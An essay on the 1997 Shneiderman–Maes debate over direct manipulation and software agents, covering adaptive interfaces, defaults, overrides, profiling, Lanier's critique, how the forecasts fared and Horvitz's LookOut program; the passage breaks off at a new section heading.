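# Direct manipulation versus automation: the 1990s interface debate and today's automated decisions about users

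## Direct manipulation, software agents and defaults

Direct manipulation lets the user operate software by acting on visible objects in fast, reversible steps and seeing the effect of each step at once, as when dragging a file into a folder. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines automation roughly as a device or program carrying out by itself a function that a person used to carry out. Software designers have argued for decades about how much of each to offer. In the best-known exchange, in 1997, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, who ran a research group on software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory, publicly debated whether people should operate programs themselves or delegate to programs that learn their preferences.

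Companies now also use software to make unrequested decisions about their users, such as which posts to show them first or whether to treat an account as a fraud risk. People were already asking in 1997 who could stop or get around such decisions, and the question has become harder to answer since.

### From typed commands to visible objects

On a command-line computer, the screen shows a short prompt and the user types an instruction in a fixed format. To copy a file on an IBM PC in the 1980s, the user typed `copy first.txt second.txt` and pressed Enter, and the machine printed "1 file(s) copied". The user had to remember the command word, the order of the two names, and where the spaces and full stops went. Line editors, used for editing text, also took typed commands, such as `UP 6` to move up six lines. They displayed one line of a document at a time, which Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation*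 (1983), likened to looking at the world through a cardboard tube.

Display editors showed a full screen of text with a visible cursor, and closed the gap as soon as the user deleted a word. Shneiderman cites measurements by Teresa Roberts in which people took half as long with them as with line editors. Similarly, when the user changed one figure in a set of accounts, VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, updated every figure on the screen that depended on it. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, trace the idea behind these products back to Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's 1963 drawing program, and suppose that it took twenty years to spread mostly because the hardware cost too much.

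Shneiderman's contribution was to ask what these systems had in common and to give it a name. He later dated the name to 1982, though it already appears in an abstract of May 1981, Shneiderman's *Direct manipulation*. His method was to talk to people who loved their software and look for the features behind their delight. That is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis and a poor way to test one, since he began with the converts, and he did say that each feature still needed research. By 1997 he had settled on three principles, which Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, states more or less as follows:

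1. The objects and actions of interest stay represented on the screen continuously.
2. The user performs physical actions or presses labelled buttons instead of writing in a complex syntax.
3. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object of interest is visible immediately.

(The 1983 article had a fourth, that beginners should be able to get by on a few commands and add others as they go.)

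To move a file called `report.txt` into a folder called `archive` on a Unix system, the user types `mv report.txt archive`. If the folder exists, the command moves the file into it. If the folder does not exist, perhaps because its real name is `archives`, the command renames the file to `archive`. The screen shows nothing in either case, so the user has to list the files with another command to find out which happened.

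With a mouse, the user sees the file and the folder as icons and drags the file onto the folder. The file's icon leaves its old place at once. If it went into the wrong folder, the user drags it back. The Unix mistake cannot occur here, because nobody can point at a folder that is not on the screen, but a slip of the hand can still drop the file into a neighboring folder.

Some ways of controlling a computer are more direct than others. In *Direct manipulation*, a short piece about the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts (1989) rank four ways of moving a circle in a drawing, from most to least direct. The first is dragging it across the screen with a finger. With a mouse, the hand moves away from the screen. With arrow keys, the hand's movements don't resemble the circle's, and with a typed command, the finger movements hardly matter.

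*A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation*, by Margono and Shneiderman, tested whether direct manipulation helps beginners. Thirty people, most of whom had never used a computer, were taught to create, copy, rename and erase files on both an IBM PC and an Apple Macintosh. After two rounds of practice, they did the four tasks from memory. They averaged 5.77 minutes and 2.03 errors with the PC's typed commands, compared with 4.80 minutes and 0.80 errors with the Macintosh's icons and menus. Eighteen participants preferred the Macintosh and ten preferred the PC.

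The difference in errors is statistically significant, but the difference in time is not by the usual standard (p < 0.10). Half of the people who had never used a mouse had trouble remembering when to select, open or drag, and five of them struggled with it throughout. The two machines also had different screens and keyboards, so direct manipulation may not explain all of the gap.

### Why an interface feels direct

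Shneiderman's principles describe systems that people liked, but they do not explain why people liked them. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, three researchers at the University of California, San Diego, set out to explain this. They assume that an interface feels direct when using it takes little mental effort, and they attribute that effort to two gaps. The *gulf of execution* lies between what a person wants and the actions that the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to tell whether the goal has been reached. In their example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. If the gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to read it repeatedly and work out the rate, which would be unnecessary if the gauge showed the rate itself.

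Each gulf consists of two kinds of distance. *Semantic distance* is the gap between what the user has in mind and what the available commands and displays can mean, and it is too large in the case of the level gauge. *Articulatory distance* is the gap between a meaning and its physical form. This distance is small when a user pushes a mouse left to move a pointer left, because the action resembles the result. It is larger when a user types the command `mv` to move a file, because the letters don't resemble moving.

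Practice complicates this account. The paper quotes an expert in vi, a text editor controlled by terse keyboard commands, whose fingers type `dw` as soon as the expert thinks of deleting a word. The expert asks how anything could be more direct. Hutchins and colleagues answer that the gulf is as wide as ever, but this user has learned to cross it without noticing. They therefore credit the user's years of work rather than the editor's designers.

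They also think that low effort is only half of what people mean by directness. The other half is what they call *direct engagement*, the feeling of handling the things themselves. Most earlier interfaces followed the model of a conversation, in which the user describes an action and the machine describes the outcome. A direct manipulation interface is more like a small world in which the user acts. For example, a command line prints a list of file names, and nothing the user does to a printed name changes the file. In a desktop window, the user can pick up an item in the list and do something with it. The items could be words instead of pictures, as long as the user could act on them.

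The same paper acknowledges what direct manipulation does badly. The clearest example is repetition, since renaming four hundred files is easier with a short script than with four hundred gestures. Pointing works for individual files but much less well for a class of things, such as every file older than a year, because the class has no icon to point at. Precision depends on the user's hand. Making a task more vivid does not help someone who does not understand it. The paper also raises the concern that an interface modelled on the way people already think will keep them from finding new ways to think.

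Shneiderman also raised more mundane objections to his own idea. An icon can take as long to learn as a word, it can suggest operations that the program does not allow, and an experienced user would rather see fifty file names than ten pictures. *Direct Manipulation* (Nielsen, 2023) still lists precision among the technique's limits, along with accessibility.

A script is already a modest kind of delegation, since a person describes the job once and the machine repeats it. But someone has to notice that the job is repetitive, write the script and maintain it, and most people will not. Maes proposed software that would learn the pattern by recording what the user does.

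### Agents, adaptive interfaces, defaults and overrides

The word *agent* now covers AI systems that carry out long tasks on instruction, but its 1997 meaning was narrower. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Maes defines a software agent as software that is personalised to one user's habits and interests, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and changes as the user's interests change.

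*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a prototype mail program that learns where its owner files messages. Each time the user dealt with a message, the program stored the action and the message's features, such as its sender, recipients and subject words. When a new message arrived, the program found the few most similar stored cases, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well, and used them to compute a likely action and a level of confidence. It suggested the action if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was also above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and so could let the program file newsletters freely but require near certainty before it deleted anything.

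Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, call a system *adaptable* if the user can change it and *adaptive* if it changes itself based on assumptions about what the user needs. A menu with a short section at the top for favourite commands can be either. Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, built one version in which the software chose the commands for the top section and another in which the user did. Oppermann and colleagues also describe three intermediate steps between adaptive and adaptable systems, in which the system notifies the user before changing anything, offers changes for the user to choose from, or supplies tools for a change the user wants.

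A *default* is what happens if the user chooses nothing. For example, a new phone rings with the manufacturer's ringtone until its owner picks another. Defaults matter because many people never choose, so even an adaptable program often stays as its maker set it up. Experimenters have measured this effect. Oppermann and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which novices hardly ever used the tools for customising an interface and experienced users made only limited use of them.

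An *override* is a means of stopping, reversing or bypassing an automated decision. For example, a driver using cruise control can regain control of the speed by touching the brake. People do use overrides. Shneiderman points to pilots who switch off automatic piloting devices, and takes this as evidence that people avoid complex behaviour they cannot predict. But an override only helps someone who knows there is a decision to override. If a mail program moves a message and its owner never finds out, being able to move it back doesn't help. The record of automated actions in Maes and Kozierok's prototype therefore matters as much as the thresholds.

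### Three kinds of automated decision

Some automated decisions determine how the interface looks. Before 1997, researchers had proposed software that would adjust the order of menu items, the length of messages or the content of help screens to suit the user's apparent skill. Other decisions determine what the software does for the user, such as filing mail or answering a meeting invitation. Still others classify the user, as when a bank's software scores a loan applicant as a poor risk, or a website estimates that a visitor is under eighteen and hides some of its pages. This last activity is usually called *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

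The borders are not clean. A mail agent has to keep a model of its user, and a menu that changes when someone clicks quickly has in effect classified that person as an expert. A ranked feed, a stream of posts ordered by predictions about the reader, arranges a screen, does a job of selection and rests on a profile, all at once. What sets classification apart, it seems to me more than anything else about it,

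 is where a mistake lands. A wrong guess by the mail agent puts a message in the wrong folder, where its owner can find it. A wrong guess by the bank's software costs the applicant a loan, and the applicant may never see the score.

The 1990s debate was mainly about interfaces that rearrange themselves and tasks that people delegate. Maes spoke of agents for films, web pages and e-mail, and said she had chosen such applications because errors in them do little harm. Many current disputes, such as those over credit scoring, concern classification, where errors can do a lot of harm.

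In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman showed a display that came close to the later problem of automated decisions about users, although neither speaker discussed the connection. Built for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice, it plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. It was an exemplary use of direct manipulation, because an official could click on any point to get the details. But the young people shown on the display had no control over it. Although no software decided anything in this case, it shows that the principle "the user should be in control" does not cover people who appear in a system without operating it.

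Even Maes, who argued for delegation, held that users must be able to bypass the agent. If an agent rearranges a menu or misfiles a message, the user needs a way to restore the old order or move the message back. It is less obvious how a person could bypass a classification. They would have to learn that it exists, see what it is based on, and have some way to get it corrected or set aside. Letting people switch it off would sometimes defeat its purpose, for example if suspects could disable a fraud detector.

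Oppermann and colleagues had met a milder version of this difficulty in teaching software. For office programs they report proposals that leave the user in charge, able to switch adaptation off, reject any proposed change and keep sole control over the records of their own behaviour. For tutoring programs they argue the reverse, because students often misjudge how much they have understood. The program must therefore assess students without letting them rewrite the assessment at will. When the program and the student disagree, Oppermann and colleagues want the program to check the student's opinion, for example by direct dialogue. This argument supports an exception to Maes's condition, but it depends on the software classifying students for their own benefit, so a lender or an advertiser cannot easily use it.

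## What Shneiderman and Maes argued in 1997

Maes stated her condition, that users must be able to bypass the agent, in the closing minutes of a debate in which she and Shneiderman kept finding that they agreed. They debated twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI 97, a large conference on human-computer interaction in Atlanta. The magazine *interactions* printed excerpts from both debates. The Atlanta organisers expected about 2,500 people. In their press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), they forecast a huge impact on interface design but admitted that successful agents were very rare.

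Shneiderman was attacking software agents when they hardly existed outside laboratories, advertising videos and a few failed products, and Maes was mostly defending programs her own group had built. Neither could cite an agent with millions of users, so much of what they said was prediction, and some of it can now be checked.

### Shneiderman's case against agents

In *Beyond intelligent machines*, Shneiderman (1993) had already objected to calling computers intelligent. He held that a computer is no more intelligent than a wooden pencil, and that people who get used to treating machines like people may end up treating other people like machines. He also thought that a designer who sets out to imitate a butler will not think of things that no butler could do.

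By 1997 Shneiderman was putting more emphasis on how adaptive software affects its users. If a program rearranges its menus because it has inferred from fast clicking that the user is now an expert, the user has to stop and work out what happened. Shneiderman argues in his conference paper that even occasional surprises of this kind put people off a system, and that people quickly come to distrust software whose guesses are sometimes wrong. He doesn't think asking permission first solves the problem, because the question is itself an interruption. That objection also applies to Maes's mail program, which made suggestions whenever its confidence passed the "tell-me" threshold. But some interruptions are much less disruptive than others. A suggestion at the edge of the screen is easier to ignore than a box that blocks the user's work until someone answers it.

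Shneiderman also doubted that software can work out what people want from their behaviour or from a vague statement of their goals. When people choose from a visible display, the program doesn't have to guess, and they can notice and correct mistakes because they see the result of each step immediately. In an experiment by Margono and Shneiderman, beginners made fewer errors with icons than with typed commands. But the experiment didn't include an agent, so it can't show whether people make fewer errors with direct manipulation than with agents.

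Shneiderman argued that unpredictable software makes people anxious because they cannot tell what it will do next or how to undo what it has done. He also believed that people want a sense of mastery, the feeling at the end of the day that they did the job themselves, and in the debate he complained that "some magical agent" takes this away. A better agent would weaken his points about prediction, error and anxiety, because it would surprise people less and guess wrong less often. But it would not weaken his point about mastery, and might strengthen it, since people would have less to be proud of if a perfect agent did the work.

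Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He said at the start that it would be the central issue, and near the end he repeated the word three times in a row. He worried that talk of intelligent machines leads people to blame the machine. In 1993 he was collecting newspaper headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", which leave out whoever programmed or operated the computer. He also worried that users of agents lacked what they needed to be responsible. He argued that designers of financial, medical and military systems give operators detailed feedback because the operators will have to answer for what happens, whereas designers of agents rarely let users monitor the agent or see what it had inferred about them.

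His paper adds that agent advocates usually avoid the subject. This was a little unfair to Maes. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, now in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, she had said that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner did not want. The mail program she built with Kozierok also kept a record of its automatic actions. Still, in the debate she said only briefly that people should take responsibility for their agents because the software runs on their behalf, and that she did not see why the problem was specific to agents. Her answer works well enough for instructions the owner gave, but less well for rules the program inferred, because the owner never specifically approved them.

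Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While the two debated in Atlanta, Alan Wexelblat took pictures with it, and almost all of them came out useless. Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman split the blame between himself, for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat, for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer, for giving no feedback. He told the story to show that agents need knowledgeable users. It also shows how hard it is to get the "clear placement of responsibility" he calls for in his paper, even with a device whose purpose nobody disputes. The obvious fix is to keep autofocus and add a mark in the viewfinder showing where the camera will focus.

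### What he inferred from the displays

Shneiderman and Maes each had fifteen minutes for an opening statement. Shneiderman spent most of his time showing videos of software from his laboratory. One program, FilmFinder, showed about 1,500 films as marks on a chart. The horizontal axis showed the year, the vertical axis showed popularity in video rentals, and colour showed the type of film. The user could drag a slider to remove films that were too long, press a button to keep only dramas, or pick an actor such as Sean Connery. The chart updated within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking one brought up a description.

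The chart of young offenders in Maryland worked in the same way. The department's rules required a decision on each treatment plan within 25 days, and viewers could see that many cases had taken far longer. The chart also contained some odd yellow lines, which Shneiderman's team first took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found that these young people all came from one county, had arrived on the same day and faced the same narcotics possession charge. They had been caught in drug raids, and officials had put them on treatment plans together. Shneiderman concluded that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye can pick up in a tenth of a second.

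Another video showed LifeLines, which displayed one young person's cases and placements as lines on a single screen, with critical facts such as a suicide risk visible from the start. Shneiderman drew a general method from these examples: show everything first, let people zoom in and filter out what they don't want, and give details when they ask. He argued that people who work this way feel in control and can therefore be responsible for what they decide.

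The drug raids are good evidence that people find things in a display that they were not looking for, but weak evidence against agents. A program that flagged unusual clusters might also have found the shared arrival date, and a designer could add one to the chart. A member of the audience told Shneiderman that the videos seemed entirely irrelevant, because everyone would take the best visualisation they could get, and asked for examples of agents doing harm. Shneiderman did not really answer the question, replying that he had praised Maes's Firefly and that words such as "smart" mislead designers into leaving out important things.

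The claim that feeling in control makes people responsible is also shaky. An official can answer for a delay because they have seen that the case is two months old, and they could answer for it just as well if a program had pointed that out.

### Control panels instead of adaptive agents

Shneiderman accepted automation but wanted people to specify it themselves, and his model was the control panel. In 1997, people used control panels for small settings such as the speed of a blinking cursor or the format of dates. He wanted to extend them to much larger jobs, and pointed to style sheets that format a whole document and software that runs a task at set times or when another task finishes.

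He proposed programming by direct manipulation for jobs that no panel covers. Car radios already offered a modest version, in which the driver tunes to a station and holds down a button to save it, then presses the button to return to it. A graphical macro would let users save and replay a sequence of steps on a screen in the same way. He called it embarrassing that fifteen years of graphical interfaces had produced no good tool for this. He also wanted people to be able to halt such a job midway and undo unexpected damage, which amounts to requiring an override for automation that the user has written.

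EAGER, a program Allen Cypher built for Apple's HyperCard, shows the contrast with agents most clearly. It monitored the user's actions, and when it detected two similar sequences, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to carry out the rest. Cypher tested it with seven people and had encouraging results on two tasks, but the approach proved difficult to generalise. Shneiderman would rather have given users the recorder without the agent. He preferred the design of HyperCard itself, which had several levels, from browsing up to writing scripts. Users chose when to move up, rather than being moved up by software that timed their clicks.

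Many people never open the control panel. Shneiderman noticed that users are often content to remain experts at the lowest level, and he considered this a reasonable preference, but some of them may not have known about the other levels. Oppermann and colleagues cite research in which novices hardly ever customised anything, which suggests that a control panel gives control to a minority and leaves everyone else with the manufacturer's default.

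Both sides often cited the video recorder. Shneiderman used people who don't believe they can program one as evidence that users shy away from complex, unpredictable behaviour. The example is awkward for him because a recorder's timer is a control panel that does exactly what its owner sets it to do, and people still failed to use it. Maes took the clocks flashing 12:00 in millions of homes as evidence that ordinary people could not manage ever more devices by pressing buttons. By 1997, newer recorders set their clocks from a broadcast signal, a small act of delegation that nobody seems to have minded. Opponents of agents replied that such simple tricks would not scale up to complex problems.

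### Maes's case for delegation

Maes put her position most strongly in her statement for the Atlanta debate, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997). She argued that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation" if untrained people are to use computers and networks effectively.

Maes argued that twenty years earlier, every file on a computer was where its user had put it, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. The web changed all the time, and so many people had built it, with so little common structure, that she did not believe anyone could draw a picture of it. That lack of structure is a problem for FilmFinder's approach. A designer can plot films because they have years and rental figures, but a web page about diving and another about tax law have no such axes in common.

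The users had also changed, from professionals to consumers with no training, and each person had more and more to keep track of. Maes argued that at some point an overloaded person has to delegate, as professors do with their students. She had been blunter in 1995, saying in remarks that Elon University also preserves that she didn't think better interfaces were going to solve the problem.

Maes also argued that people sometimes don't want to do a task themselves, however easy it is. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it, because she did not want to bother with cars. People choosing a film sometimes want to be couch potatoes too. Improving direct manipulation doesn't address this argument, which has probably held up better than anything else she said.

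Maes used the word "agent" for quite different programs. One was Letizia, which Henry Lieberman built in her group. It recorded the web pages a person visited and extracted the keywords they had in common. While the person read a page, Letizia followed its links a few steps ahead and checked the pages there against those keywords. It suggested the pages that matched and took no other action. For example, someone who had read a lot about scuba diving might open an entertainment site and learn that some pages about diving in Florida were a few clicks away.

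Firefly recommended music and films using a technique now called collaborative filtering. Maes explains it with restaurants in *Intelligence Augmentation*, a January 1998 interview with Edge. Users say which restaurants they like. The software finds the people whose answers are most similar to a given user's and recommends places they like that the user hasn't tried. It needs no information about food. Maes liked brains and kidneys, so an average of everyone's opinions would not have helped her.

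Kasbah was a marketplace for second-hand goods. Maes's example was a seller with a U2 album who wants $12 for it, will go as low as $9, and has two months to sell it. The seller enters these figures and tells the program to drop the price only near the end. The program then bargains with buyers, or with their programs, while its owner does something else. Two hundred people had tried it, and her group was preparing to offer it to 15,000 people at MIT.

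As Maes described it, the Kasbah seller learns nothing about its owner. The owner sets an opening price, a floor, a deadline and a bargaining style, so the seller looks much more like Shneiderman's control panel than like Maes's own definition of an agent. Letizia, by contrast, guesses at people's interests but takes no action for them. Guessing and acting need separate arguments, because Shneiderman's worries about prediction apply to software that guesses, while his worries about responsibility apply mainly to software that acts. Both sets of worries applied to Maes's mail program once its confidence passed the "do-it" threshold, because it then acted on its guesses.

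Maes denied that using an agent means giving up all control. She compared it to taking a car to a mechanic, where the owner says what to fix and leaves the details to the mechanic. She accepted that delegation leaves people ignorant of what they delegate, and didn't mind as long as they could always call someone when the car broke down.

### Lanier's objection

The complaint that agents make people stupid came mainly from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual reality. His criticism was harsher than anything Shneiderman said. In *Agents of Alienation* (1995), he calls the idea of intelligent agents both wrong and evil.

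Lanier observes that when people are told a program is smart, they defer to it and begin to think of it as a person. The program works with a fixed set of categories, and users gradually limit their behaviour to those categories, so its guesses come out right. The program then appears intelligent, although only the user has changed. Lanier thought he saw this happening to owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, who favoured notes like "Call Mom!" because these fitted its database.

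Lanier considered an obvious reply, that users could be allowed to see and edit the profile an agent keeps of them. He wrote that this would satisfy him completely, but that the program would no longer be an agent because it would have no autonomy left. This seems wrong, or at least seems to depend on treating autonomy as a kind of secrecy. A mail program with an editable profile can still file messages on its own. Lanier's argument does show that hiding the profile adds nothing useful, and Shneiderman and Maes agreed with him on this. In one of her slides, Maes advised designers to make the user model available to the user.

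In a second essay, *My Problem with Agents*, Lanier predicts that advertisers will study how agents choose and shape their wares to attract them, while ordinary people without that knowledge become invisible. He also remarks that many people already arrange their lives to look good to the crude databases that calculate credit ratings. Here he comes closer than either debater to the problem of automated decisions about users, since people who need a loan have a strong reason to live in whatever way raises their score, whereas they can ignore a film recommendation.

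Maes took part of this seriously. In the 1998 interview with Edge, she granted that every extension of a person is also an amputation. For example, people who rely on a pocket calculator forget how to do sums in their heads. She was happy to lose the skill of checking the fridge for milk, but she did not want people to lose the habit of browsing the news, because an agent that keeps supplying more of what they already like could leave them reading a single type of story.

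Her group had therefore built a personalised newspaper in two versions. One showed the reader only the articles the software selected, and the other showed the whole newspaper with those articles highlighted. Readers of the highlighted version could bypass the software's guesses by looking elsewhere on the page, whereas readers of the other version would have to find another newspaper to see what was left out.

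Maes responded less convincingly when her interviewer, John Brockman, pointed out that most people would end up with agents belonging to companies that wanted to sell them things. She said that the profile must belong to the user alone, and cited a standard that Firefly and Netscape had proposed and Microsoft had later joined. Under it, the browser would store the profile and the user would approve each website's request for it. Brockman asked whether this was naive, and she said no. He was right on this point, since large online services now generally keep their profiles of users on their own servers.

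### Half a point, and a way round the agent

Shneiderman began his rebuttal by offering to celebrate Maes. He quoted an earlier text in which she wrote that agents would appear on the screen as living entities with facial expressions, then said there were now two Pattie Maeses and he preferred the new one. She replied that he had confused her software agents with her group's separate research on animated characters.

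Maes's position had changed less than Shneiderman claimed. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a 1994 article in which she already calls agents a "complementary style of interaction". In the same article, she says that the direct manipulation metaphor will have to change. She seems to have believed throughout that programs would need good visible controls as well as agents, and that people would do less and less of their work with the controls.

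Shneiderman made his own concession on adaptive interfaces, saying he would "concede half a point". He argued that people want software to be predictable at the interface, but that it can adapt freely underneath as long as users can still predict what will happen. When someone saves a file, for example, the computer manages disk space and compression, but the file is there when the user wants it back. Similarly, a car's engine adjusts itself to the temperature, and the driver just turns the key.

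Shneiderman put Firefly's collaborative filtering on the lower level too, but the distinction between levels doesn't hold for it. The disk software adapts to keep the result the same, whereas Firefly adapts to change the list of films, which is what the user came for. A user can predict that clicking on a title will open its page, but not which titles will appear, and a predictable recommendation would be of little use. Either Shneiderman conceded more than half a point, or he only meant that the controls must stay the same while the content varies. If he meant the latter, a ranked feed passes his test even if its readers have no influence on the order of the posts.

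Maes's condition is stricter. In her closing remarks she called agents a complement to well-designed interfaces, not a replacement, and said that users "still need to be able to bypass the agent". Letizia meets this condition because the links on the page work as before, and Firefly meets it because people can look up films for themselves. Kasbah meets it only until there is a deal. Before then, the owner can sell the album to a friend instead, but a buyer who has agreed to pay $9 will expect to receive it.

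Maes also said that users must never *feel* out of control, and Shneiderman spoke just as often of the sense of control. A designer could produce that feeling with a button that does nothing. The bypass condition is more useful because anyone can check whether there is another way to reach the film, message or article.

During questions, someone asked whether the future belonged to a "Shneider-Maes", a combination of the two approaches. Maes had already outlined one, a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the parts of the chart that might interest the user. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set out principles for such combinations in 1999, and Shneiderman later described the goal as ensuring human control while increasing automation.

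Maes said their remaining disagreement arose because Shneiderman studied professionals working with well-organised data, while she studied people who might use the web for a couple of hours a week and faced disorganised information. Her description fits his work on court records, medical histories and anatomical images, but not FilmFinder, which anyone renting a video could have used.

They were more clearly divided over the consequences of mistakes. When a questioner asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said that she had chosen low-stakes applications and that it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman answered that in an emergency people can only do what they have rehearsed, and that operators, like the pilots in his paper, may switch off an automatic system that could have helped them. So they did not object to a learning agent that suggested films,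 but did not want one to fly a plane. They left open the many uses in between. Lanier had asked what would happen when agents shopped for people's medicine or their children's education, and nobody on the platform addressed his question.

### Facts and values

Shneiderman ended by pleading with the audience to run experiments, and in his paper he complained that user models were much discussed but that there was little evidence they worked. But neither speaker described a study in which people did the same task with and without an agent. Shneiderman cited tests in which people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for houses than by typing questions in English, but those tests did not involve delegating a task to an agent. Maes mentioned Kasbah's 200 users without saying how they had fared.

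Many of the claims could have been tested. Experimenters later measured whether a rearranged menu slows people down. They can also measure how many wrong guesses it takes before people stop trusting a program, or whether busy people delegate more. Other claims were about what makes a working life go well, and a survey of how many people agreed with each side would not show who was right. Maes was content never to learn about engines, and Shneiderman thought people should be able to take pride in what they had done.

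An experiment could test whether people blame a computer more readily when its makers call it intelligent, but not whether the owner should pay for an agent's bad purchase. Some claims mix both kinds of question. Shneiderman's favourite premise, that most users want to be in control, sounds like a finding, and he said that usability studies at Maryland supported it. But he never said what he would conclude if most people turned out to prefer letting software act for them. If he would still have wanted them in control, his argument depended less on this premise than on his belief that people should be responsible for what they do with a computer.

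### How the forecasts turned out

Shneiderman was most clearly wrong about natural language. He told the audience that natural language interaction had not been a success, and listed the products that had disappeared: Symantec's Q&A, a database program called Intellect, and Lotus HAL, which took typed English instructions for spreadsheets. He said direct manipulation was the technology that had survived. That was accurate in 1997 but a poor guide to what came next. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people use by writing to it in plain sentences. OpenAI reached a billion active users in less than four years, CTV News reported, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the number as 1.2 billion a week. Many of their requests are the kind of vague goals he doubted a computer could act on.

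Maes also underestimated how capable agents would become. According to Elon University, she said in 1995 that researchers might never succeed in building very intelligent agents with common-sense knowledge. But she was right about the method. She told the debate's audience that the agents that had proved themselves relied on machine learning or on instructions from the user, rather than on the hand-built knowledge of traditional AI, and machine learning later produced the chatbots.

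Shneiderman did not believe speech would become a generally usable tool, though he allowed for exceptions such as disabled users and people whose hands are busy. He said that speaking is slow and, unlike pointing, takes up the short-term memory that people need for solving problems. Maes largely agreed, and added that speech systems often failed to understand her accent.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, an agent that has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working while its owner is away. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives the example of someone who hears after work that a competitor has released a rival product, phones the agent to have a launch plan reworked, and finds the new plan ready in the morning. Another Chinese account, 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), lists voice control for the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's programming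 tool. A general assistant that takes orders by telephone is hard to reconcile with Shneiderman's forecast. His point about memory may still be correct, because OpenAI's figure counts people who talk and people who type together, and someone who phones in an errand and hangs up doesn't need to talk and solve the problem at the same time.

Shneiderman was also sure that human-like interfaces had no future, and cited Microsoft's BOB, a failed product with cartoon helpers. A year later, the CHI 98 organisers wrote in *Computer scientist insists on machines that make people smart*, their publicity for a lecture he gave, that he still considered the goal of intelligent or human-like interfaces misguided. Companies did not abandon the idea. Dots, for example, has big eyes, and its owner can name it and make it look like a frog or a rice ball. Such designs may still prove to be a bad idea for the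 reasons he gave.

Maes's most ambitious prediction was that almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had in 1997. Dots comes close to her definition of an agent, but OpenAI launched it for subscribers to two of its paid plans, a much smaller group than she predicted. Her timing was also poor. According to Elon University, she expected in 1995 that her mail agent would be a product in about two years. She told the debate's audience that the web browser would be everyone's only interface within a year.

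Direct manipulation has also survived, and it now appears inside chatbots. OpenAI (2026) describes in its ChatGPT release notes how users can draw a sketch for the software to turn into a picture, then open the picture and attach comments on what they want changed. Maes's milder claim, that agents and visible controls belong together, has held up much better than her statement for the Atlanta debate.

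Lanier's forecast of an arms race between agents and the people trying to manipulate them also looks more plausible than it did. When Maes spoke to Rogers in January 2025 for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, one of her concerns was how easily agents could still be tricked. She was as optimistic about automation as ever, but she called the engineers "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She warned that their recklessness could cause another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, though none has come so far.

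## Theories in which user control and automation are compatible

Shneiderman and Maes agreed in 1997 that agents and visible controls could work side by side, but neither said how a program should decide whether to act or leave its user alone. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a rule for that decision in 1999. In 2020, Shneiderman made the broader claim that good design can give people high levels of both control and automation in the same product. The main difficulty with this claim is working out what it means, whereas Horvitz's rule is narrow and precise.

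### LookOut

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software may start the next step. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* lists twelve principles for designing one, most of which address the problem that software will often guess wrong about what people want. For example, designers should make a bad guess easy to reject. A program should also do less when it is unsure, because a small correct step helps more than a large one that the user has to undo.

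Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the message's words how likely the user was to want the calendar next. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It could interpret "tomorrow" in yesterday's message as today. If it could not find a particular day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

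Horvitz also studied when LookOut should make these offers. He measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut therefore waited longer after opening a longer message, up to a limit. In one mode it spoke through an animated character, which nodded and disappeared if the user said "go away".

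LookOut met Maes's condition that users must be able to bypass the agent. Outlook's own menus still worked, and people could click an icon to call LookOut when it hadn't offered help. In a manual mode, it acted only when the user clicked that icon. It could still show a red tick whenever it would otherwise have acted, and the user could point at the icon to see what it would have done. This seems a good way to decide whether to trust a program, since people can see what it would do for a week before they let it act.

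Maes and Kozierok had left users of their mail program to choose its two thresholds. Horvitz explained where such numbers should come from.

### Where to set the threshold

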